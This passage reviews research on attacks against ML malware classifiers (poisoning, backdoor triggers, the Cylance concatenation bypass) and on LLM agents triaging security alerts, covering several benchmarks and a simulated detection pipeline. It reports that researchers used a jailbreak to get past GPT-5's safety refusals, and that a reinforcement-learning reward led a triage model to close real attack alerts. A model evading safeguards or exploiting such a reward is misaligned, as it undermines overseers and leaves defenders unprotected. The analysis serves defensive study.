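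The experiment used 13 antivirus engines, eight classifiers, and 30 malicious and 30 benign target files. For each target, the poisoned copies made up 0.06% of the training data, which would be 360 files in a set the size of EMBER's. The classifiers misclassified 92% of the targets on average. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on ordinary files. The best of six defences reduced the attack's success rate only to 82%.

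This attacker doesn't need to know the victim's features, a large advantage over the attacker in the 2020 study. But the attack works only on files chosen in advance, whereas a backdoor trigger can hide any malware that carries it. An attacker with a new program would have to plant copies and wait for the vendor to retrain before releasing it.

Yang and colleagues assumed that developers would collect the poisoned files and train on the engines' labels. They tested part of that chain by submitting altered files to VirusTotal. The altered benign files drew enough detections to meet the thresholds that dataset builders commonly use to label a file "malicious". The altered malicious files drew far fewer detections than before, but the researchers claim only a "potential" risk of evasion. Making a classifier flag a competitor's software therefore looks more practical at present than making it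 ignore malware. Vendors should be able to weaken either attack by adding files they have checked themselves to the training data.

*SoK* (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they rarely considered clean-label attacks and often relied on toy datasets. In its own tests, good results on those datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tested backdoor poisoning and evasion on a classifier paired with a drift detector, which looks for files unlike the training data. The backdoor worked against the classifier alone at least 90% of the time in several settings, but an attacker must also evade the drift detector when the two are used together.

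### Evasion and the Cylance bypass

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a file so that an already trained model misclassifies it. The best-known example against a commercial malware classifier involved CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry that used a neural network. On 18 July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a way to make CylancePROTECT accept known malware.

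SC Media reports that Cylance's programmers had whitelisted certain files from a popular video game, perhaps because the product had been raising false alarms about them. Skylight's researchers copied text from the game's main program and added it to the end of malware samples. The malware still worked, but Skylight said the product missed almost 90% of the 384 altered samples. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own test result as 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker with several samples would soon find one that passed.

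Cylance's learned model failed after a measure apparently meant to reduce false positives made it vulnerable. Some 3CX customers created a similar gap with their exceptions, but they knew those exceptions existed, whereas Cylance's customers could not inspect the model's bias in favour of a video game.

BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was not a "universal bypass", because it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances and the product had others, such as script and memory controls. This is a fair defence of the product as a whole, but not of the classifier. BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not outweigh the rest, and removed the most easily manipulated features. Customers' machines began receiving the fix automatically on 21 July.

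In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing company SE Labs had tried the original technique and others against the new version, which caught every variation. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement does not give the number of samples. In August, the CERT Coordination Center had expected the patch to stop the published technique but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left room for similar ones. It based this on experience with image recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether the same was true of program files.

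Later results suggest that adding text to a file is not a reliable attack on its own. Canale tried it on 1,000 malware files that MalConv detected. Random bytes never worked, and bytes from benign programs worked at most 1% of the time. An attacker with full access to the model could calculate better padding, but ten kilobytes of it hid only 16.8% of the files. MalConv was much more likely to misclassify an ordinary program from an unfamiliar compiler. The whitelisting probably made Cylance's model so easy to evade.

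These results apply only to the attacks tested. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared defences against two evasion methods, PGD and MalGuise, on a classifier designed to adapt to drift. Defences built for one method left the classifier vulnerable to the other. A clean result like SE Labs' is therefore weak evidence about techniques the testers did not try.

### Confirmed attacks

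Vassilev and colleagues list the Cylance bypass among researchers' demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild, but they also describe real attackers evading a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 altered to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images, rather than the mathematical optimisation common in laboratory attacks.

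Documented poisoning of security data is rarer, and according to the taxonomy it is difficult because the attacker has to influence training. The taxonomy's clearest security example is Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to corrupt around 2016 by sending millions of emails. It also lists an incident in which someone submitted many variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, credits the security company McAfee with the discovery. Someone had generated the variants with a tool that rewrites code. Some of them could not run but received the ransomware family's label anyway, which shows that non-working files can enter a shared collection labelled as malicious. AVID's record does not identify a product that made worse decisions as a result.

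In an older case that did reach customers, Microsoft's antivirus software began to quarantine legitimate printer code in March 2013. Dennis Batchelder, who led the company's malware research, took about six hours to find the cause, according to an account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the printer file. Microsoft had classified the copy as malware, and its software then flagged the original because the two looked similar. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* reports that Batchelder's team later found thousands of good files altered in this way.

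The deception exploited the industry's habit of trusting shared samples and verdicts. Krebs on Security (2015) recalls a 2010 experiment in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, detected them as malicious. Kaspersky publicised the experiment to expose vendors that copied their rivals' detections without checking. In 2015 two former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had tricked competitors into flagging good files. Kaspersky's chief executive called the report false, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and nobody has publicly identified the culprit.

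The printer case resembles the label spoofing that researchers described 12 years later, and it produced real false positives. The published accounts do not establish whether a learned model or a hand-written signature matched the printer code, so the case may not count as data poisoning in the strict sense.

The NIST taxonomy records no case in which criminals used a hidden trigger to get malware past a commercial classifier. Attackers have easier methods, since they can revise a file until the scanners pass it and use it the same day. The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a triggered file that got through would look like any other false negative. The vendor would have to search its old training data to find out why the model missed it.

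## Language models that close alerts about real attacks

A defence can miss an attack that its detector has caught if whoever triages the alert closes it as harmless. People made that mistake at 3CX, and language-model agents that triage alerts make it too. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent, and each closed at least 40% of the alerts about real attacks. All five used a model from early 2025, and nearly all the attack alerts were of one simple kind, so the rates are weak evidence of how the best current products perform. The records of what the agents searched for are more useful, because they show which search patterns accompanied the wrong decisions.

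### A test with 1,247 alerts

The ALERT-BENCH benchmark gives an agent one alert and asks it to escalate the alert to an analyst or close it. The agent has to find its own evidence by searching a live SIEM. It can look up other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an account or a network address, count events, and look for unusual patterns. The logs come from a public dataset and cover four days of ordinary activity and one multi-stage attack. The dataset marks which events belonged to the attack, so the researchers could check every decision.

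The sample has 1,247 alerts; 225 concern the attack and 1,022 are harmless. Every agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some of the counts below come from the paper, and the others follow from its published rates.

| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 | 15 |
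| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 | 69 |

The missed share therefore ran from 40.4% to 70.2%. Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best and used the fewest tokens (word fragments), about 5,000 per alert, while Chain-of-Verification did worst with about 33,000.

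Most of the missed alerts could be judged correctly, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one method. A SOC that ran all five methods and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed only 26. It would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to its analysts and paid for five investigations of every alert.

### Empty searches treated as evidence of safety

ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The other four methods showed the same pattern. Across all five, 211 of the 602 wrong closures followed investigations that found no records.

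An agent's log search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the agent searched the wrong hour, used a term that does not appear in the logs, or looked for events that aren't logged. If a search is so narrow that it usually finds nothing whether or not the alert is a real attack, an empty result barely changes the odds that it is one.

Across the five methods, the agents closed an alert 1,148 times without retrieving any records, and 937 of those closures (82%) were correct. But 82% of the alerts in the sample were harmless, so closing alerts at random would have been correct about as often.

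Searching for longer did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but 11.9% after two empty results. This is a correlation, and some attacks may leave so few traces that their alerts are hard to judge whatever the agent does. However, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records (85 and 79). ReAct seems to have missed more attacks largely because it more often found no records, rather than because it judged the records it found less well.

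### Reviews that broke correct decisions

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both reconsider their first decision, and in both cases this introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132.

Self-Refine did harm mostly by turning correct closures into false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. It lost only about six of the attack alerts it had caught. Chain-of-Verification did harm by wrongly dismissing real attacks, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67.

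Both methods had about 90% of their decisions right before the review, so a reviewer was more likely to reverse a correct decision than to fix an error unless it chose its changes well. Reviewing helps only if more than half of the changes are right, and here only about one in six was. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine reinterpreted what it had already read without retrieving any new records. 3CX did something similar when it rescanned its application with the same service.

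Tsegai and colleagues also compared how much the agents searched before closing an alert and before escalating one. Closing should require the more thorough search, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert but may never look at a closed one. The agents made about as many searches before closing as before escalating, and four of the five methods retrieved fewer records before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. This difference partly reflects the earlier finding that agents tended to close an alert when their searches found nothing.

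### AIDA, a system with separate roles

The researchers then designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides triage among four components. All four work from a shared ledger of evidence and decisions, which they can add to but not overwrite.

The Strategist, a language model, chooses what to search for. After at most five searches, it must give a verdict and cite evidence for it. It is supposed to record an empty result as a gap in the evidence unless something else provides a harmless explanation for the alert.

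The Executor is ordinary software that runs the searches. It labels each one as successful, empty or failed, so that a crashed search is not mistaken for one that found nothing.

The Adversary, also a language model, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if something important is missing. Hiding the reasoning is meant to avoid the problem with self-review, in which the reviewer starts from the same reasoning that produced the error.

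The model's third role is the Judge, which reviews the verdict and the objection, then either decides or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while closing it requires a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing.

In one case, the alert concerned a successful login to a mailbox. The Strategist found seven such logins from one address within three minutes and concluded that an attacker was using a script. The Adversary replied that there were no failed logins and no connections from outside the network, and that mail programs often reconnect like this. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

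With the same model and the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed seven alerts about real attacks, or 3.1% of all the attack alerts, while Direct-Prompt closed 91. AIDA escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, compared with 135 for Direct-Prompt. Twelve of the alerts AIDA escalated were harmless. Each AIDA investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with under 2 cents for the cheapest of the five methods.

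The Adversary and the Judge do not explain the fall from 91 to seven. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. The review removed false alarms but did not catch any additional attack alerts, because the Strategist had already caught all 218.

A smaller experiment supports this. On 300 alerts, 54 of them about the attack, the Strategist alone missed four, as many as the full system. It raised five false alarms, compared with the full system's one, and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

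The reduction in missed attacks must come from whatever separates the Strategist from the five earlier methods, and its instructions are a likely cause. The Strategist is told that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, that finding no related events does not show that an alert is harmless, and that for a scan, the alert itself may be the only sign. None of the reported experiments gives these instructions to Direct-Prompt, so adding those few sentences to it might have achieved much of the reduction without the other roles.

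The design's performance also depends on the model that runs it. On the same 300 alerts, AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 score with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. With Llama 3.1 8B, an older and slightly smaller model, it missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts.

### A test that two rules could pass

The attack alerts were easy to recognise by the rule that had raised them. Two of the SIEM's hand-written rules, both triggered by error responses from a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. The attacker was guessing the addresses of hidden folders and checking for flaws in WordPress, a program for building websites, and wrong guesses produce errors. A SOC that escalated only the alerts from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts.

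The shortcut would fail on most real networks, where broken links and mistyped addresses constantly cause the same errors. It works here only because the sample has no harmless web errors, which the agents could not have known. The agents' failures are still useful evidence, because an agent that closes 40% of the alerts from a noisy web scan is unlikely to do better against a careful intruder. AIDA's success is much weaker evidence, because recognising a scan is very different from recognising an intruder who signs in with a stolen password.

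Only five attack alerts were of other kinds. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning (searching for programs that accept connections) and one of the two about an account gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to draw a conclusion from, but they give no reason to expect the 3.1% rate to hold for harder attacks.

The number of missed alerts also overstates the number of missed attacks. All 225 alerts belong to one campaign, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them. An analyst who opened any of those 67 would probably have found the scan.

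Tuning may also have inflated AIDA's results. The researchers adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They kept these out of the test, but a scan produces many nearly identical alerts, so the two sets may have had a lot in common.

A second scenario from the same family of datasets partly addresses this concern. It included password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and AIDA ran on it with unchanged instructions. AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless alerts. With so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%. The paper does not break down the attack alerts by type, so they too may be mostly scans. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the scan and found only the original alert. The other two roles then agreed to close it.

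The main sample also had a far higher share of attacks (18%) than is found in practice. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a real SOC in which 0.01% of network alerts concerned true attacks, a category that might not include a scan like this one. AIDA escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts. If both of its error rates stayed the same at that base rate, fewer than one in 100 of its escalations would concern a real attack.

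Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They tested AIDA on only one family of datasets and say that logs collected independently from real SOCs would test it further. AIDA starts from an existing alert, so it cannot help when the detector has missed the attack. It had no access to information about staff roles or approved maintenance, which an analyst would use to explain many alerts. The researchers have not studied how analysts would use its reports, and they recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

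### When the evidence comes with the alert

Newer models do much better at triage when they are given the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark in which the agent receives an alert and a recording of the network traffic around it. GPT-5 closed three of 55 attack alerts and escalated none of 80 harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, closed eight attack alerts and escalated 34 harmless ones. GPT-5 may have done better than the models in ALERT-BENCH because it is a better model, because it was given the evidence or because the cases were easier. The two studies differ in all three respects.

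SIABench also includes 25 longer investigations with 229 questions in total, such as which machine an intruder came from and what the intruder ran. Models did less well on these. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of 11 models, answered on average 82% of the questions in each investigation but got every answer right in only eight of the 25. Many questions depend on earlier ones, so an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from the traffic, for example, cannot then say what the document does.

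Jajodia and colleagues sorted the failures by how each attempt ended. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions, usually after a few failed commands. Llama 3.1 8B ran out of turns on 63%, often repeating the same command. GPT-5 almost never gave up. Most of its failures were wrong answers, which are harder for a SOC to notice because they look like finished work. Weaker models also investigated superficially, for example by naming the address with the most traffic as the attacker.

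GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors, and the researchers completed the tests only by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. A safety filter may stop a defender's agent in the middle of an investigation because material from a real attack can look like a request for help with one.

### Suspicious names and the opposite error

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found that models flagged harmless logs as attacks. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios and gives a model a computer's logs in batches, so the model doesn't need to search. The model must either decide whether the logs show an attack or find a particular step in one. On logs from a public US military research dataset, all five models recognised all five attacks in the yes-or-no task. But Gemini 2.5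 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless batches, and even GPT-5 flagged 12.

The models seldom raised the same false alarms, and only 19 came from at least four of the five. In 18 of these, the models' written explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, and in 17 on the order of events, although a model's explanation does not prove what caused its decision. Two models cited the name of a harmless scheduled task, "clear_logs", as a sign that someone was destroying evidence. An analyst would find that name suspicious too, but could ask the administrator who had created the task. Anand and colleagues thought that four of the 19 were hard to label without such outside information.

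Over-suspicious models still missed attacks. In the same military dataset, the best model found only seven of 19 cases in which an intruder moved to another machine.

Models may judge mainly by the text they are shown, which would explain the apparent contradiction between the results of AuditBench and ALERT-BENCH. A large set of log lines usually includes something with an alarming name, while an empty search result contains nothing alarming. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

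In AuditBench, GPT-5 mini's F1 score on finding stolen data rose from 0.12 to 0.62 when the researchers rewrote their prompts with more specific descriptions of data theft and common false alarms. This makes it more plausible that the Strategist's instructions account for much of AIDA's improvement. But Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at the yes-or-no task with its new prompt.

### Slow attacks and missing logs

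Two benchmarks that test newer models cover the harder attacks that ALERT-BENCH mostly lacks. Every case in them contains an attack, so they measure how much of the attack an agent uncovers, not whether the agent would have closed the alert.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at a security company, simulated businesses with hundreds of thousands of logged events and added 74 kinds of attack. Agents running GPT-5.5 found 82% to 88% of the addresses and domains linked to the attacks, but 28% to 39% of those they reported were unrelated to the attacks. The agents did worst on attacks without an obvious anomaly. They reached 38% to 75% of the expected conclusions in invoice fraud spread over several weeks, and 52% to 72% when a departing employee copied files with a valid account. They typically noticed the first suspicious event but failed to follow what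 came later.

APTInvestBench reconstructs intrusions from published reports on espionage groups and, in some tests, removes part of the logs. Agents built on 11 models retrieved, on average, enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the available logs could prove, but their final reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%. With all the logs available, GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%.

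In one reconstruction, an agent with the full logs found the records showing which program had created a malicious file. Wang and colleagues then removed the network logs but kept the file-creation records. On the second attempt, the agent queried a web log that was no longer available and never retrieved the file-creation records.

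## A whole detection pipeline measured under a limit on false alarms

ALERT-BENCH and similar benchmarks start from an alert, so they provide little information about attacks that never raised one. In the study that also tested file classifiers, Canale measured a whole detection chain in a simulated company, from log entries to the alerts that reach an analyst. A language model that triaged every alert removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had found. Improving the alerts and limiting what the model could close prevented nearly all of the loss of real attacks. Even then, the chain found only 17% of attacks of types that had not been used to tune its rules.

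### The simulated company

Canale modelled the company on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 software services that run on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day, including sign-ins, program starts, code changes, database reads and network connections. The sources belong to five layers: employees' computers, administrative work, server control, running programs and performance monitoring.

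The simulator adds 26 types of attack and labels every event that is part of an attack. In one type, an employee takes emergency access when there is no emergency. In another, a service copies whole tables of user data. Eighteen types leave traces in one layer, and eight leave traces in two or three. The simulator also adds harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as nightly backups and engineers repairing a real fault.

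The chain has three stages. Detectors, which include signatures and models of each person's normal behaviour, turn events into signals, most of them too weak to justify an alert. Fusion combines signals about the same person, device or service into a risk score and raises an alert when the score is high enough. A language model then triages the alert, labelling it "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" based on up to 25 of the underlying events and context such as the person's role and usual hours. In one test, 422,509 events a day produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts for the model.

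### Recall within ten false alarms a day

Canale's main measure is the recall a detector achieves before it exceeds ten false alarms a day. To calculate it, one sorts the alerts by score, works down the list until the false alarms pass the limit, and counts the attacks with at least one alert above that point. Using this measure completely changes the ranking of the detectors.

| Method | False alarms a day, no limit | Recall, no limit | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
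|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Models of normal behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Fusion using the rules with exceptions | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with links between people, devices and services | 19 | 71% | 71% |

With no limit on false alarms, signatures have the highest recall in the table, but they produce a false alarm every 19 seconds. Under a limit of 100 false alarms a day, they found 1% of the attacks. A signature match can give little indication of how urgent it is, so the real attacks are scattered through the queue.

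Much of the improvement came from routine maintenance. During a 12-hour warm-up, the software identified rules that kept firing on harmless activity and added exceptions for them, as SOC staff do by hand. Fusion beat raw signatures by 49 percentage points, but beat these maintained rules by only 11 to 19.

The idea of a daily limit is older. Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, ranked employees' daily activity and measured recall for a fixed number of reviews a day. They argued that analysts cannot carry unused time over to the next day, and that a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. They also assumed an analyst who sees a real attack will recognise it. In Canale's recall figures, an attack likewise counts as found once an alert about it reaches an analyst, although people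 at 3CX dismissed such an alert.

A limit on false alarms also differs from a limit on work, because analysts have to read an alert before they know it is false. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) instead counts the attack alerts among a fixed number of alerts at the top of the queue. Canale made a similar calculation with dossiers, each of which collects a day's alerts about one person, device or service. A team that opened the ten highest-ranked dossiers each day would have found 46% of the attacks with linked fusion and 25% with the maintained rules.

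The recall figures in the table also benefit from hindsight, since finding the threshold at which false alarms reach ten requires knowing which alerts are false. Canale therefore chose thresholds on three simulated worlds (separately generated versions of the company) and applied them to seven others. Linked fusion kept its 71% recall but exceeded ten false alarms a day in three of the seven. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of another kind of intrusion detector, similarly found that a threshold set on harmless data does not necessarily keep the number of false alarms stable. The limit is useful for comparing detectors, but a SOC cannot assume it will hold.

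### How weak signals add up

Fusion first reduces the weight of signals from rules that fire often. If a signal has score s and its rule fires f times a day, its weight is

w = s / (1 + f/10)

A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. This formula produced 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount, without reducing recall.

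Each signal then raises the risk r of the person, device or service it concerns to

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7, and either two different signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5.

Suppose an intruder takes over an engineer's laptop. The laptop runs an unfamiliar program, and soon afterwards the engineer's account opens an administration tool at 3 a.m. These two signals each have a weight of 0.4. The company's inventory lists the laptop as the engineer's, so both count towards the engineer, whose risk becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. A service the engineer has just used then contacts a particular server for the first time, a signal with a weight of 0.5. If fusion scores the engineer and the service separately, neither score reaches the 0.7 needed for an alert.

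Linked fusion also passes 40% of each signal's weight to connected people, devices and services. The engineer receives 0.2 from the service's signal, which raises the engineer's risk to 1 − 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.71, enough for an alert. Anything with more than 150 connections does not pass risk on, because a popular service would otherwise raise risk across the company.

To measure what the links contributed, Canale removed them and kept everything else the same. With at most ten false alarms a day, the links raised recall on the 121 attacks that crossed layers from 0.62 to 0.81, which is about 23 more attacks detected. On the 238 attacks confined to one layer, they raised recall only from 0.63 to 0.66, as expected when there is little to connect.

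The method depends on accurate records. When Canale withheld the device inventory, fusion could not link a laptop to its owner, so each could trigger an alert, and false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day. The discount for common signals can also cause fusion to miss attacks. In a company that installed 300 new harmless programs a day, fusion's recall on attacks using a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%, because new programs were no longer unusual.

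Within the limit, no method found bulk copying that was visible in only one log, because these attacks gave no useful signals to combine. Canale then added a detector that compared the volume of data with what was normal for that hour, and linked fusion found 29 of 39 such attacks with no extra false alarms. Because the detector was added after this failure was seen, the result is little evidence of how well the pipeline would find other kinds of attack that its detectors don't cover.

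### Better precision, fewer attacks found

Canale tested the triage model on a two-day world in which fusion had found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, cut the false alarms to 2.7 a day but closed every alert about 17 of the 39 attacks. Gemini 4, Google's much stronger current model, left 3.3 false alarms a day and closed every alert about 12 of the attacks. Precision rose from 57% to 88% with either model, while overall recall fell from 53% to 30% with flash-lite and 37% with Gemini 4.

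The same error rates can look even better when attacks are rarer. Suppose a SOC receives 100 false alarms and ten alerts about ten different attacks, so precision is 10/110, or 9%. A model that removes 90% of the false alarms and about 40% of the real alerts leaves ten false alarms and six real alerts, which raises precision to 6/16, or nearly 40%. At ten minutes an alert, the SOC has saved 15 hours of work on false alarms but missed four attacks that its detectors had found.

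Analysts would probably welcome the new queue, because more than a third of its alerts are real, but they would not see the four attacks missing from it. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a system that closed every alert would leave analysts no work, so a reduction in workload means little unless the share of attacks missed is also known. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes measuring how much a system shortens the queue while missing no more than a fixed share of attacks, such as 2%. Neither Gemini model came close to meeting that limit here.

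The models missed attacks because they judged real events harmless. Neither cited an event that was missing from the alert. Letting flash-lite search the logs raised its recall from 30% to 47%, but also raised false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Both models closed alerts for more attacks when the attacker had written plausible explanations into the logs.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's remedy is a fixed policy, written as ordinary software, that determines which alerts the model may close. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst, as do rare and severe signals such as a program trying to load code into a server's kernel. The model triages the rest, but the software accepts a "benign" verdict only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9.

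The complete pipeline combines this policy with linked fusion and Gemini 4. Across three two-day worlds, its detectors and fusion found 127 of 209 attacks, or 61%. Of those, 102 reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

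Canale's comparisons suggest that linked fusion mattered more than the policy, though the paper gives the policy much of the credit. Without the policy, Gemini 4 would have lost only four of the 127 attacks and left fewer false alarms, 3.3 a day. In the one world where Canale compared the two kinds of fusion, final recall with Gemini 4 was 37% without links and 67% with them, at the same number of false alarms. Linked fusion raises alerts about several of the people and machines an attack touches, so the model loses the attack only if it closes all of those alerts.

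The policy is mainly useful as protection against a bad model. Even if Gemini 4 had closed every alert it was allowed to, analysts would still have received alerts about 102 attacks. This protection matters more when the model is weak or an attacker has learned how to mislead a good one.

The sample of 25 attacks is also small, and losing none of them is compatible with a true loss rate of 10%. Canale generated three new worlds after fixing the design, and Gemini 4 lost four attacks in them. The pipeline kept 57% of all attacks in those worlds, again at 5.8 false alarms a day.

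### Attacks the rules were not tuned for

The 61% average combines very different results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Canale wrote 16 of the 26 attack types before tuning the rules and the other ten afterwards. In the three original worlds, the pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) and 14 of 81 of the later types (17%). The stages before Gemini 4 had already missed the 67 later-type attacks that went undetected, so Gemini 4 did not cause the difference.

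Canale's main explanation is that the pipeline was tuned to known attacks, but the later types may also have been harder for it to detect. Three of the ten are the bulk-copying attacks for which it had no suitable detector. Three others, including sign-ins from two distant cities within minutes, could be caught almost only by a detector that learns the usual order of events, which Canale had left out because it produced too many false alarms. The 17% therefore reflects both unfamiliar attacks and known blind spots, though a company facing such attacks would miss them in either case.

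### Training a small model to triage

Some organisations cannot send their logs to an outside company, so Canale also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage. The model first learned from alerts labelled with the correct verdict, which is supervised training. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried several answers to each alert and training favoured the higher-scoring ones.

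To test generalisation, Canale left the ten later attack types out of the training data. After one pass of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the 83 alerts about those attacks. Reinforcement learning raised that share in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. The share of alerts about familiar attacks that the model wrongly closed also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%.

The scoring may explain why. Closing a false alarm earned one point, and closing an attack lost one. Sending an alert for review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. If p is the probability that an alert concerns an attack, the expected scores (leaving aside a smaller reward for citing the right evidence) are:

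- closing the alert: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending it for review: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore scores better whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximised its score would close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack, which few SOCs would accept.

Canale tested the explanation by making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large. In one pair of runs, wrong closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43%, but in the other they rose from 68% to 70%. The explanation could still be right, because the training method compares answers within small groups and rescales the differences. The size of the penalty therefore cancels out when a group contains only closures and reviews.

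Of the 83 alerts, 56 concerned unjustified emergency access, so the percentages mostly describe how the model handled that one attack type. In a separate run that included every attack type in training, reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16%. The results are a warning about this reward and training set, but they do not show that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for triage.

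A second pass of supervised training worked much better. The model closed 13% of the alerts about unfamiliar attacks and still closed 89% of the false alarms. In the complete pipeline it lost no attacks in the three original worlds, though it left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4. But all the trained versions reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because all their training examples contained that number. The policy's confidence check therefore accepted every closure, and only its rule about high-risk alerts still had any effect.

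### How far the results carry over to real companies

Canale is the study's only author and also wrote the earlier essay that set out the design being tested. The code and results are public, which makes the work easier to check, and many of the findings are unfavourable to the design. But the simulated company logs every layer and keeps accurate records of who owns what, which makes conditions nearly ideal for linking evidence.

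It also faces between 35 and 49 attacks a day, which is unrealistically many for 200 people. An alert counts as correct if any of its events belongs to an attack, so with attacks this common, some alerts caused mainly by harmless activity probably count as correct. Precision would certainly be lower in practice. At one attack a month and 5.8 false alarms a day, the complete pipeline would raise about 174 false alarms a month and detect roughly three in five attacks.

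Results on real logs were poor. Canale ran the behavioural and fusion methods on 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers had attacked the network. Employees constantly signed in to machines they had not used before, so models of normal behaviour raised 32,000 false alarms a day. Within the limit of ten false alarms a day, only one version of fusion found anything, and its single alert covered 19 of 169 cases. The data had only one kind of log and no ownership records, so fusion had little to link. On detailed records from a single computer in a US military research exercise, linked fusion found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day, and no method found any of the three within the limit.

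Fusion lost its lead even on simulated data from another source. In a public dataset of insider attacks, models of normal behaviour found 53% of the cases within ten false alarms a day, compared with 47% for linked fusion. Fusion raised far fewer false alarms, 5.4 a day in total, but a SOC that can handle ten would have found more cases with the simpler method.

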